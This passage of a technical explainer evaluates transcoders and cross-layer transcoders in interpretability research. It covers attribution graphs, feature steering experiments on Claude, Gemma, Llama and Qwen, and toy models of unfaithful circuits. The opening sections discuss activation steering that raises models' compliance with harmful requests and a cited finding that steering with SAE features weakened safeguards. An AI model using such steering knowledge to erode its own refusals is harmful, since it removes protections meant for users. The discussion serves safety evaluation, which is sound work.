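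Adding $\alpha D v$ to the *original* Llama would distinguish the two explanations. If compliance stayed low, the direction would be responsible, whereas if it rose, the protection would come from the transcoder's unsteered output. Yu and colleagues don't report this test. In the Gemma models, the cut-off at zero complicates the test, because a negative entry in $v$ has no effect on a feature that is already inactive.

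### Why this isn't evidence for ordinary transcoders

The study's main comparison changes two things at once. The baseline steers a dense activation in a model with no protective training, while the replacement has both sparse features and protective training. Separating their effects would take two more runs:

| What is steered | Sparse features? | Protective training of the component? | Tested? |
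|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | no | no | yes |
| Ordinary transcoder | yes | no | no |
| Original MLP, retrained on the three-part loss | no | yes | no |
| Supervised Transcoder Replacement | yes | yes | yes |

The appendices of *STR* break the results down by dataset and question type, but they contain no run with an ordinary transcoder or an SAE. An ordinary transcoder would probably have been easy to test, because a version without the protective training presumably existed. Choosing 256 relevant features before the supervised training makes sense only if the transcoder already had meaningful features.

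Two of the reported runs are partial controls. The unsteered replacement complies with harmful requests about as often as the original, so replacing the MLP doesn't by itself make the model much safer. OPIUM on the original model adds a protective objective without a sparse dictionary. On Llama, that was enough to keep compliance near its unsteered level (17.41% against 17.16%). On Gemma-3-4B, it left compliance at 38.85%, but this doesn't show that sparse features are necessary there, because the methods differ in other ways. OPIUM adjusts a single vector and trains on a later layer's activations, whereas the replacement adjusts hundreds of millions of weights and trains on the model's outputs.

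Some evidence also suggests that sparse features don't by themselves protect a model from side effects. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and others in which steering with harmless-looking SAE features weakened models' safeguards. Nobody seems to have run the same test with ordinary transcoders.

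## How well do transcoders predict what an intervention will do to the original model?

Transcoders predict the direction of an intervention's effect fairly well one layer after the edit, but much less well many layers later. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing predictions from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with what happened in the original model. They didn't test an SAE this way, so nobody knows whether an SAE's predictions would be worse. Researchers have also used such predictions to plan edits that change a model's answer, for instance from the capital of Texas to the capital of California. Many of these edits work, though usually at strengths and in layers that the researchers found by trial and error.

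### How a transcoder makes a forecast

The forecast comes from the local replacement model for one prompt, in which attention patterns, normalisation factors and reconstruction errors stay fixed. Everything between two features is then linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. An attribution graph is a map of these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the reconstruction errors and the likeliest next tokens. The arrow from feature $i$ to feature $j$ has a weight, which is the amount that $i$ adds to the input of $j$. At a single token position, and before normalisation, the weight for a CLT feature is

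$$A_{i \to j} = z_i \sum_k d_i^{\,k} \cdot e_j ,$$

where $d_i^{\,k}$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes to the MLP output of layer $k$. The sum runs from the layer of feature $i$ to the last layer before feature $j$. Arrows between features at different positions also include whatever the attention heads carry across.

Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 2 units of input from a "Dallas" feature and 1 from elsewhere, so its activation is 3. A "say Austin" feature receives 3 units from "Texas" and 1 from a "capital" feature, so its activation is 4. If a researcher ablates "Dallas", the predicted activations are 1 for "Texas" and 2 for "say Austin". If the researcher multiplies "Dallas" by −1 instead, the input to "Texas" becomes $-2 + 1 = -1$. "Texas" then switches off, and "say Austin" falls to 1.

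Real graphs often have hundreds of nodes even after pruning, so Ameisen and colleagues summarise them with an influence score. They take the absolute value of every arrow and rescale the arrows entering each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled arrows, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all the paths between them. If $\tilde A$ is the matrix of rescaled arrows, the influences are the entries of

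$$B = \tilde A + \tilde A^2 + \tilde A^3 + \dots = (I - \tilde A)^{-1} - I .$$

In the example, "Dallas" supplies two-thirds of the input to "Texas", which supplies three-quarters of the input to "say Austin". The influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac12$, and ablating "Dallas" halves the activation of "say Austin". The influence score matches the effect of the ablation here because every contribution is positive and no feature switches off. The score ignores signs, so it predicts how much a feature will change but not whether it will rise or fall.

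Most predictions researchers have tested are about groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve prompts for which the next word was "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They therefore combined features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand and edited each group as a unit. A successful edit is evidence about the group, but the effects of individual features could still vary.

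### Editing a feature that writes to several layers

To test a prediction, the researcher makes the same edit in the original model. For an ordinary transcoder, this means changing the output of one MLP. A CLT feature can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs, and editing each contribution as the model runs can count the feature's effect twice, as the first section explained.

Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes 2 units of a concept to the output of layer 2 and 1 unit to the output of layer 3. Suppose also that layer 3 of the original model writes its unit only because it reads the 2 units from layer 2. Subtracting the 2 units at layer 2 then makes layer 3 write 1 unit less. If the researcher also subtracts the feature's unit at layer 3, the total reduction is 4 units, although the feature accounts for only 3.

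Constrained patching avoids this by taking the MLP outputs from an unedited run, subtracting 2 units from layer 2's output and 1 from layer 3's, and fixing both outputs at the resulting values. Layer 3's MLP can't respond to the change in layer 2, so the total reduction is 3 units. The MLPs from layer 4 onward run normally.

The researcher could also end the edited range at layer 2 and let layer 3 respond. In this example, layer 3 would write 1 unit less in response, and the total reduction would again be 3 units. But if an attention head was actually the source of layer 3's unit, layer 3 would keep writing that unit, and the total reduction would be only 2 units. A short range therefore tests whether the CLT is right about the later writes, whereas using a long range means assuming it is.

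Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a group of features can change the answer, but it makes the size of the effect a poor test of the prediction. They also describe an alternative called iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond to the edit. It captures more of the indirect effects, but errors build up through repeated encoding and decoding.

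In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give most weight to changes in the model's outputs, because direct effects inside the edited range are bound to match the graph.

### From Austin to Sacramento

In the best-known example from "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both routes lead to "say Austin". The "Dallas" features also contribute to "Austin" directly.

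Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, then inhibited each group in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". The effects were narrow in that each edit left a group on the other route mostly unchanged, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't test the model's abilities outside the prompt.

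To change the state, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the "California" features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to places other than US states sometimes worked too, but needed larger edits.

In *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for making these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap on Gemma-2-2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4, set the "California" features to ten times their original values, and kept both changes in place across layers 16 to 21. The five most likely next tokens changed as follows:

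| Before the edit | Probability | After the edit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

The edit made the expected answer, "Sacramento", the most likely one and barely changed the probabilities of "not" and "the". This is some evidence that the edit's effect is narrow, at least on this prompt. But "San" was the second most likely answer, presumably as the start of "San Francisco" or "San Diego", which suggests that the "California" features also promote Californian place names in general. Some of the rise in "Sacramento" could come from this association rather than from the step that looks up a capital. Making the same edit in a question about the state's largest city would help separate these two effects.

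Multiplying a feature by −4 subtracts five times its contribution, so the swap shows little about how much the answer depends on these features at their usual strength. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc, and they often had to add new features at well above the levels they normally reach.

Moving the same features into different contexts gives better evidence of predictability. Lindsey and colleagues took "synonym" features from an English prompt and used them to replace the "antonym" features in English, French and Chinese prompts about the opposite of "small". The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. The edit used an unnatural strength, six times the features' activation in the synonym prompt, but its effect was consistent across the three languages, beginning at about four times that activation in each.

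They found something similar with arithmetic. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in some academic citations, where the model can work out the year of publication from the journal's volume number. In one citation, replacing this feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as its role in sums would suggest. The effects on sums themselves were less predictable. For 36+59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 gave 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 plus 6 would end in 2.

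These examples are all successes that the researchers chose to report. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't infer from these examples how often a forecast would hold for an arbitrary prompt.

### How closely forecasts and measurements agree

Ameisen and colleagues ran three broader checks. In the first, they ablated each active feature on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the original and ablated outputs. They then compared three predictors of the effect's size: the feature's influence on the output through all paths, its direct arrow to the output, and its activation. Influence predicted the effects best, followed by the direct arrow. Influence's advantage over the direct arrow suggests that many of the graph's indirect paths exist in the original model.

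The second check, also on 20 prompts, measured how features affect each other. They ablated each feature from its own layer to two layers later and recorded the change in every later feature as a fraction of its original activation. The rank correlation between influence and the size of this change was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

This is good agreement, but some of it is automatic because the pairs include features whose direct connections fall inside the edited range. The check also compares only absolute values, so a feature predicted by the graph to fall by half would count as a success if it rose by half. A rank correlation can also be high even if every prediction is ten times too large, as long as the order is right.

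The third check compared the local replacement model with the original more directly, by making the same small change in both at one token position and measuring how each model's activity at every later layer differed from its unedited run. Some changes altered a feature, some added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, and some added a random direction.

One layer after the edit, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means that for every 0.8 units along the real change, the forecast has 0.6 units at right angles to it. If the forecast is as long as the real change, the squared error relative to that length is

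$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4 ,$$

which matches the reported figure. (A forecast only 60% as long would give the same error.) One layer on, the forecast could therefore be about the right size, with the whole error in its direction.

The transcoder's forecast diverges further from the original model with each layer. Its direction gets gradually less accurate, while its size can become extremely inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happens because the normalisation factors are held fixed, whereas in the original model they change with the size of the residual stream and limit how far an edit can grow. Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better, but predicted the direction of changes slightly less accurately and their size clearly less accurately. The next section describes a toy model in which a transcoder matches the original model's activity but gets its mechanism wrong.

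Even these figures leave out a large source of error, changes in attention, because both models ran with their attention patterns frozen. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that fire on the tokens after "(B)" in the prompt. It didn't show why the model had picked 1945. Further interventions found three "correct answer" features that play a crucial role, apparently by directing attention. Editing such a feature could change the answer completely, and the graph would not predict that change.

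The Texas swap works well even though forecasts decay quickly, because success requires only that one token overtake another, and the researcher can increase the intervention's strength until that happens. A forecast with the right sign but a badly wrong size would pass this test.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared CLTs with ordinary transcoders trained on every layer. The cosines were broadly similar. The ordinary transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the edit, but in the largest ones the errors then built up slightly faster. So letting features write to several layers doesn't clearly improve predictions of an intervention's effects.

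Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) produce shorter and more complete graphs than ordinary transcoders. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. On another prompt, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the prompt's tokens with a CLT, compared with 37% with ordinary transcoders, and the rest came from reconstruction errors. Individual neurons, with weak activations set to zero, did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on reconstruction and interpretability. These results measure how much a graph explains and how easy it is to read, but a readable graph can still predict the effects of an intervention poorly.

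Researchers could run the same tests on SAEs by estimating one feature's influence on another from gradients through the MLPs between them, then ablating features and comparing the estimates with the measured effects. Without SAE results to compare against, a correlation of 0.72 shows that transcoder forecasts are useful but not that transcoders are the reason.

### Planning features in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested predictions from ordinary transcoders in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their main task, features for a planned noun such as "accountant" help the model choose "an" over "a". Ablating or amplifying these features had a clear effect only where the right article was "an".

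The graphs had already suggested this asymmetry. On "an" examples, more of the total influence on the output passed through the planning features when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. On "a" examples, the difference was weaker and in the opposite direction. The graphs therefore predicted where an intervention would matter, which could not have been predicted from the texts that activate a feature.

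A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active just before the article and either promoted the planned noun or had that noun in at least five of its ten top texts. Multiplying random active features by five didn't improve the models' choices, so the improvement wasn't a general effect of amplifying features. Ablating random features occasionally did harm.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested the indirect part of the prediction. In the graphs, the planning features activate "say a/an" features, which promote the article. If this step is real, blocking it should weaken the effect. To block it, they repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so the planning features could influence the output only directly. Ablation then did less harm, and amplification worsened the choice of article as often as it improved it. This result is stronger evidence than a confirmed direct connection,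 because a frozen graph can't guarantee it.

The effect still depends on the setting. In more general steering experiments with the planning features, the models often produced the planned noun but seldom the article. Someone who had seen only the first experiment might have expected "an" to become more likely everywhere.

Rhyming was a harder test, because the effect has to last for a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen used 985 opening lines of couplets and looked for features that represent the sound to be rhymed. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original sound's features by −3 and added another sound's features at seven times their original activation. They chose both strengths by manual search. The larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed in only about 60%, so 40% is a fairly large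 effect.

Steering with the features changed the rhyme but didn't make the models choose earlier words that led up to it. With steering on, a model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the words of its original line as after the words it had written under steering. If it had chosen the steered words to lead up to the new rhyme, they should have made that rhyme more likely. A researcher could have predicted the sound of the last word from these features, but not much about the rest of the line.

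### Rhyme planning in Claude and in smaller models

Lindsey and colleagues had reported much more planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active on the newline, before the model starts the second line. The researchers suppressed both features and added a "green" feature from another poem, testing this edit at one token position at a time. It changed the final word only at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a "rabbit" or "green" feature made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

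Jacopin (*Planning or Improvisation?*, 2026) tried the same kind of edit on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The main experiment used poems that stop just before their last word. Jacopin set the features for the natural rhyme to $-s$ and one feature for another rhyme to $+s$, at each token position in turn and at eight strengths $s$ from 0.5 to 100. The table gives the probability of the new word before the edit and after the edit at the best position and strength.

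| Model and CLT | Natural rhyme (suppressed) | Before | After | Best $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | -out group | $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.482 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 features | -ee group | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.853 | 25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16,000 per layer | -ation group | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.009 | 25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20,000 per layer | -teen group | $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 |
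| Qwen3-1.7B, 20,000 per layer | -teen group | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20,000 per layer | -ation group | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 20,000 per layer | -ation group | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2.5 |

(In the Gemma poem, for example, the last word would naturally rhyme with "out", and the new word was "around".) As in Claude, the edit worked at only one position in each setting. That position was the last token of the prompt in six settings and the token before it in the seventh. Edits at the newlines had no effect. A plot of effect against position therefore has a single spike, as in the original, but the spike's location is not evidence of planning.

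An edit at the last token has the most direct route to the next word. When Jacopin added random features instead, most of them also had their largest effect there, so the location of the spike is not specific to the chosen feature. The height of the spike does depend on the feature in these two models, since no random feature raised the probability of the token it most promotes above 0.000004 in Gemma or 0.003 in Llama.

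None of the edited features was active at the last token. Setting an inactive feature to $-s$ only subtracts $s$ times its decoder direction. The experiment therefore tested decoder directions, whereas the original suppressed features that the model was using. Jacopin's earlier code had shown three rhyme features as active at this position in Gemma because it fed the encoder the residual stream from after the MLP. With the correct input, from before the MLP, all three were inactive. The steering results didn't reveal the mistake because steering with a decoder direction doesn't use the encoder.

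A model has little left to plan when a poem stops before its last word, so Jacopin also stopped the poems at the newline and let the models write the whole last line. Across 8,640 sampled lines, the edit at the newline mostly changed the next word. In Gemma, when the new word was "around", 703 of 720 steered lines began with it. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ends in the poem's original rhyme.

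The edit had a strong, predictable effect on the next word, but that effect was gone by the end of the line. With steering, 38 of the 720 lines ended in the new rhyme group, compared with 21 without it, but some of those 38 had only repeated "around" or followed it with a similar word. Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, the count was 0 with steering and 17 without. In the other models, at most 4 of 540 steered lines ended in the new rhyme group.

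To check whether the features were at fault, Jacopin ran a test in Gemma that needs no transcoder. He took pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, where their rhymes differed. At every layer, he replaced the whole residual stream at one poem's newline with the stream from the other. Gemma then produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, which is not a statistically significant difference. Choosing better features at the newline would therefore probably not have helped in this model. Gemma may instead attend to the rhyming word itself near the end of the line, which is roughly how Hanna and Ameisen think the larger Qwen-3 models rhyme.

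As Jacopin points out, these results don't refute the finding in Claude. The open models are far smaller, and planning seems to increase with size. The two studies also searched for features differently. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced back to the features that led to its last word, while Jacopin looked for decoder directions that promote rhyming words. Jacopin's method tends to find features that make the model say a word immediately.

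Jacopin did not trace back, saying that no tool makes attribution graphs for these CLTs on consumer hardware. That seems too pessimistic for Gemma and Llama, because the library by Hanna and colleagues supports CLTs for both models. They recommend a graphics card with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B, and Jacopin's has 16 GB. Repeating the experiment with features from the graphs would show how much of the difference comes from the search.

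### Unreported strengths and the choice of feature

The original poetry experiment gave no numerical strength, so anyone repeating it has to guess one. In Jacopin's settings the best value ranged from 1 to 25. For Qwen3-0.6B on the poem with "-teen" rhymes, the effect was largest at 1 and shrank as the strength rose, so a researcher who used 25 throughout would have underestimated it. (It was tiny at any strength.)

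The choice of feature made an even larger difference. In the Qwen3-0.6B setting with 16,000 features per layer, the top feature for the whole rhyme group raised the probability of the new word by a factor of 3.5, while the feature whose decoder direction was closest to that word raised it by a factor of 33,860. But for the poem with "-teen" rhymes, a feature for a whole rhyme group did about three times better than one for a single word. Such ratios also exaggerate small effects, since the increase by a factor of 33,860 brought the probability to only 0.009.

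The importance of suppressing the natural rhyme varied widely between settings. Adding the new feature without this suppression kept 96% of the full effect in one Qwen setting, one-third in another and one-fourteenth in another. If a report gives only the combined result, readers can't tell how much of the effect came from the suppression and how much from the added feature.

These choices can greatly change the result of a comparison between dictionaries. Jacopin steered Llama at the last token with the five top-ranked features from an ordinary transcoder and, separately, from a CLT. The ordinary transcoder's features raised the target's probability by 0.986, and the CLT's by less than 0.000001. The ranking counted only each CLT feature's write to its own layer. When Jacopin instead ranked the features by their largest write to any layer, the CLT's increase was between 0.87 and 0.92. On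 Gemma, the same procedure failed for both dictionaries, even though hand-picked CLT features had brought the target's probability to 0.457. A comparison of transcoders with SAEs could be skewed in the same way if its rule for picking features suits one of them better.

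## Can a transcoder match the outputs and still mispredict interventions?

Yes. Two networks can give the same output on every tested input but compute it differently, so an intervention can affect them differently. A transcoder is mechanistically faithful to an MLP to the degree that it computes the output the same way the MLP does. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues use a measurable version of this, which is how closely a replacement layer's response to changes in its input matches the original layer's.

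A transcoder can match the MLP's outputs and still mispredict interventions, because its training loss compares the two outputs only on inputs from the training text. If an edit earlier in the model shifts the input $h$ by a small amount $\delta$, the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder change by about $J_{\text{MLP}}\,\delta$ and $J_{\text{TC}}\,\delta$, where $J_{\text{MLP}}$ and $J_{\text{TC}}$ are their Jacobians at $h$. Neither Jacobian appears in the loss. If the training inputs densely fill the space around $h$, matching the outputs forces the Jacobians to match too. But if $h$ is an isolated training input, the outputs can agree exactly at $h$ while the Jacobians differ greatly.

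Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated this problem when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain, whereas a transcoder is also a hypothesis about how the model computes them, and that hypothesis can be wrong. Olah presents the note as preliminary and its claims as low-confidence, but readers can check the central example by hand.

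### A feature that memorises one input

The original model in the example replaces each coordinate of a vector with its absolute value, using two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the original neurons. Olah then makes one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear again and again, in 5% of the data in the main example. The transcoder now learns an extra feature that fires on $p$ and writes $p$:

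$$y \mathrel{+}= p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The ordinary features for the first three coordinates rotate so that they no longer fire on $p$.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$, the new feature's activation is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it writes the correct output by itself. The original solution needs three features for this input. If the sparsity penalty is activation times decoder length, it totals 3 for those three features and $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$ for the new one. This reduction is worthwhile only if $p$ is common enough, and Olah found that the product of the repetition rate and the penalty's strength determines whether such a feature forms. Here only the transcoder has memorised $p$, because the absolute-value function treats it like any other input. Real language models do memorise some of their training data, and a transcoder should reproduce that.

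Now lower the first coordinate of $p$ from 1 to 0.9, and assume that the ordinary features stay off after such a small change.

| | First three outputs for (1, 1, 1) | First three outputs for (0.9, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) |
| Transcoder | (1, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The transcoder reproduces $p$ exactly but predicts side effects on two coordinates that do not change in the original. Ablating the memorised feature would not reveal the mistake, because subtracting $p$ reduces the output to zero in the original, just as the transcoder predicts. To find the mistake, a researcher has to change an input that the feature reads.

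The feature is also a blunt tool for steering. It moves three coordinates together, although the original computes each of them separately.

### Training on small interventions

For the first three coordinates at $p$, the Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices, $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$, to the loss. Here they differ by 1 in six places, so the new penalty is 6 on an input where the output error is 0. Computing whole Jacobians for a real MLP would be very expensive, but random vectors $v$ give the same result on average, up to a constant:

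$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{TC}}\, v \rVert^2 .$$

This amounts to training the transcoder on small random interventions. In the toy model, it removed the memorised feature, but the ordinary features for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

This penalty has a loophole: a feature with large weights and a very negative bias has a large derivative when it is barely active, so a transcoder could use it to correct the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. (The tanh penalty used for CLTs makes this harder.) Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian contains one large response for the concept and nine small ones for everything else. Olah sees the small ones as artefacts that a transcoder needn't copy. Omitting them is sensible if the aim is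 a readable explanation, but an edit to the original model does produce them, so a transcoder without them will tend to underestimate side effects.

An ordinary transcoder can't match the MLP's Jacobian perfectly because, as Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out, the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian is at most the number of active features. If an MLP responded equally strongly to changes in 2,560 directions, a transcoder with 47 active features could reach a cosine similarity of at most $\sqrt{47/2560} \approx 0.14$. Real MLPs respond unevenly, so the limit is less strict, but it may account for part of the poor alignment (about 0.3) that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in Gemma 3 4B. It can't explain why the match seemed to get worse as transcoders grew in the 18-layer research model that Lindsey, Chen and colleagues studied. Memorisation might explain that, since a larger dictionary has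 more features available to fit particular inputs.

### A circuit with a missing step

Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder can only go wrong within limits, because each one has to match the model's real activity after a single nonlinear step. A CLT has more freedom, since a feature in an early layer can write the output of a much later one directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, by Lange and colleagues, shows what can happen in a network built by hand to compute

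$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1),$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The final neuron $i$ is therefore 1 only when both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so we know the true circuit, in which the inputs determine $e$ to $h$, and these determine $i$.

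Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and ordinary transcoders for comparison. Both reconstructed the output of each layer perfectly. The ordinary transcoder for the second layer read $e$ to $h$, as the real neuron does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT's second-layer features never fired, and eight first-layer features reconstructed the outputs of both layers. Four of them each fired on one of the inputs for which the whole expression is true. Each of these four wrote the intermediate results to the first layer's output and the final answer to the second's, so the CLT turned a two-step circuit into several one-step circuits.

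### Why the loss allows this

Lange and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty. A CLT's penalty depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is $\sqrt 4 = 2$, but if four separate features write those vectors, their lengths add up to 4. A TopK CLT discourages extra writes even less, because it counts only active features. Sparsity therefore does little to discourage an early feature that is already active from also writing the results of later steps.

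The Boolean task is small enough to compare some solutions by hand. All three solutions in the table reconstruct both layers exactly if learned constants supply the outputs' baseline values.

| Solution | Average number of active features | Keeps the second step? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all five neurons | 1.25 | yes |
| Copy $e$ to $h$, and compute $i$ from $a$ to $d$ with four more first-layer features | 1.25 | no |
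| Use one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate any neuron | 0.75 | no |

The extra features in the second solution have the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, with the signs changed for each true input. This solution is exactly as sparse as the real circuit, so the loss does not favor the real one. The third solution is sparser and resembles Olah's example, because with only 16 inputs, each one is a repeated data point.

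The CLT that Lange and colleagues analysed had about two active features on average, more than any of these solutions, so the pressure for sparsity can't fully explain the missing step. Their preferred remedy is to penalise the length of each layer's write separately, so that writing to four layers is penalised as much as using four features. They had not tested this when they proposed it. One researcher replied that a similar change to CLTs for Qwen 3 had made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. That report is informal and concerns a different model, but it is another reason to doubt that the low penalty on extra writes is the only cause.

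### What an edit would reveal

When the input is $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$, the values $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. In the third solution, a single feature writes all three values. The table compares the CLT's prediction for $i$ with what the original network would do if its second layer could respond.

| Edit | CLT's prediction for $i$ | Original network |
|---|---|---|
| Remove $e$ from the stream between the layers | 1 | 0 |
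| Switch the CLT feature off | 0 | 0 |
| Double the CLT feature | 2 | 3 |

Removing $e$ changes the answer from true to false, but the CLT has no connection from $e$ to $i$ and predicts no effect. This error matters because a researcher relying on the CLT's graph would call the edit harmless. Switching off the CLT feature gives the predicted result, so that test doesn't reveal the CLT's mistake about the circuit. Doubling the feature does reveal it, because $e$ and $g$ become 2 and the real neuron gives $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$ instead of the predicted 2. But if the researcher used constrained patching to hold both layers' outputs at the CLT's values, $i$ would be 2 by construction, and the doubling test would miss the mistake too.

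One reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the original model give very different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange's side replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly using different methods, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

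The suggested test could miss the problem. In the second solution, the CLT reproduces every neuron exactly for all inputs between −1 and 1. In that range, $i$ is positive only when $|a-b|$ and $|c-d|$ are both greater than 1, and it then equals $|a-b| + |c-d| - 3$, which is what the four extra features compute. The CLT would still wrongly predict that removing $e$ has no effect. Removing $e$ creates a state that no ordinary input produces, in which $a$ and $b$ differ but the model has lost the result of comparing them. The reader's standard is reasonable for predicting how a model will respond to new text, but it is too weak for predicting the effects of interventions.

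### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

In a real model, nobody knows the true circuit, so the evidence is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a closely matched set of ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the answer, whereas every layer of the ordinary transcoders contributed about equally. But the Gemma dictionaries came from different projects, so other differences between them could have affected this result.

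A concentration of features in early layers can also be harmless, because CLTs are supposed to represent a concept only once when several layers repeat it. To distinguish this from a CLT skipping a step, Lange and colleagues ask whether the earlier layer computes something different that the later layer then uses. The clearest test is to break the connection between the two layers in the original model. If the later layer only repeats the concept, the behaviour should persist.

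Skipping may partly explain why a CLT collapsed the "Copenhagen" chain into its first layer. Ameisen and colleagues report that in the graph from ordinary transcoders, "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over later layers. The CLT's graph shows none of this. If the two concepts do reinforce each other in the model, weakening "Denmark" halfway through should also weaken "Copenhagen", which the CLT's graph wouldn't predict.

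Lange and colleagues found a case where they could intervene. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT licence, a common software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the ordinary transcoders, some late features respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more of them. These features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering them with a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

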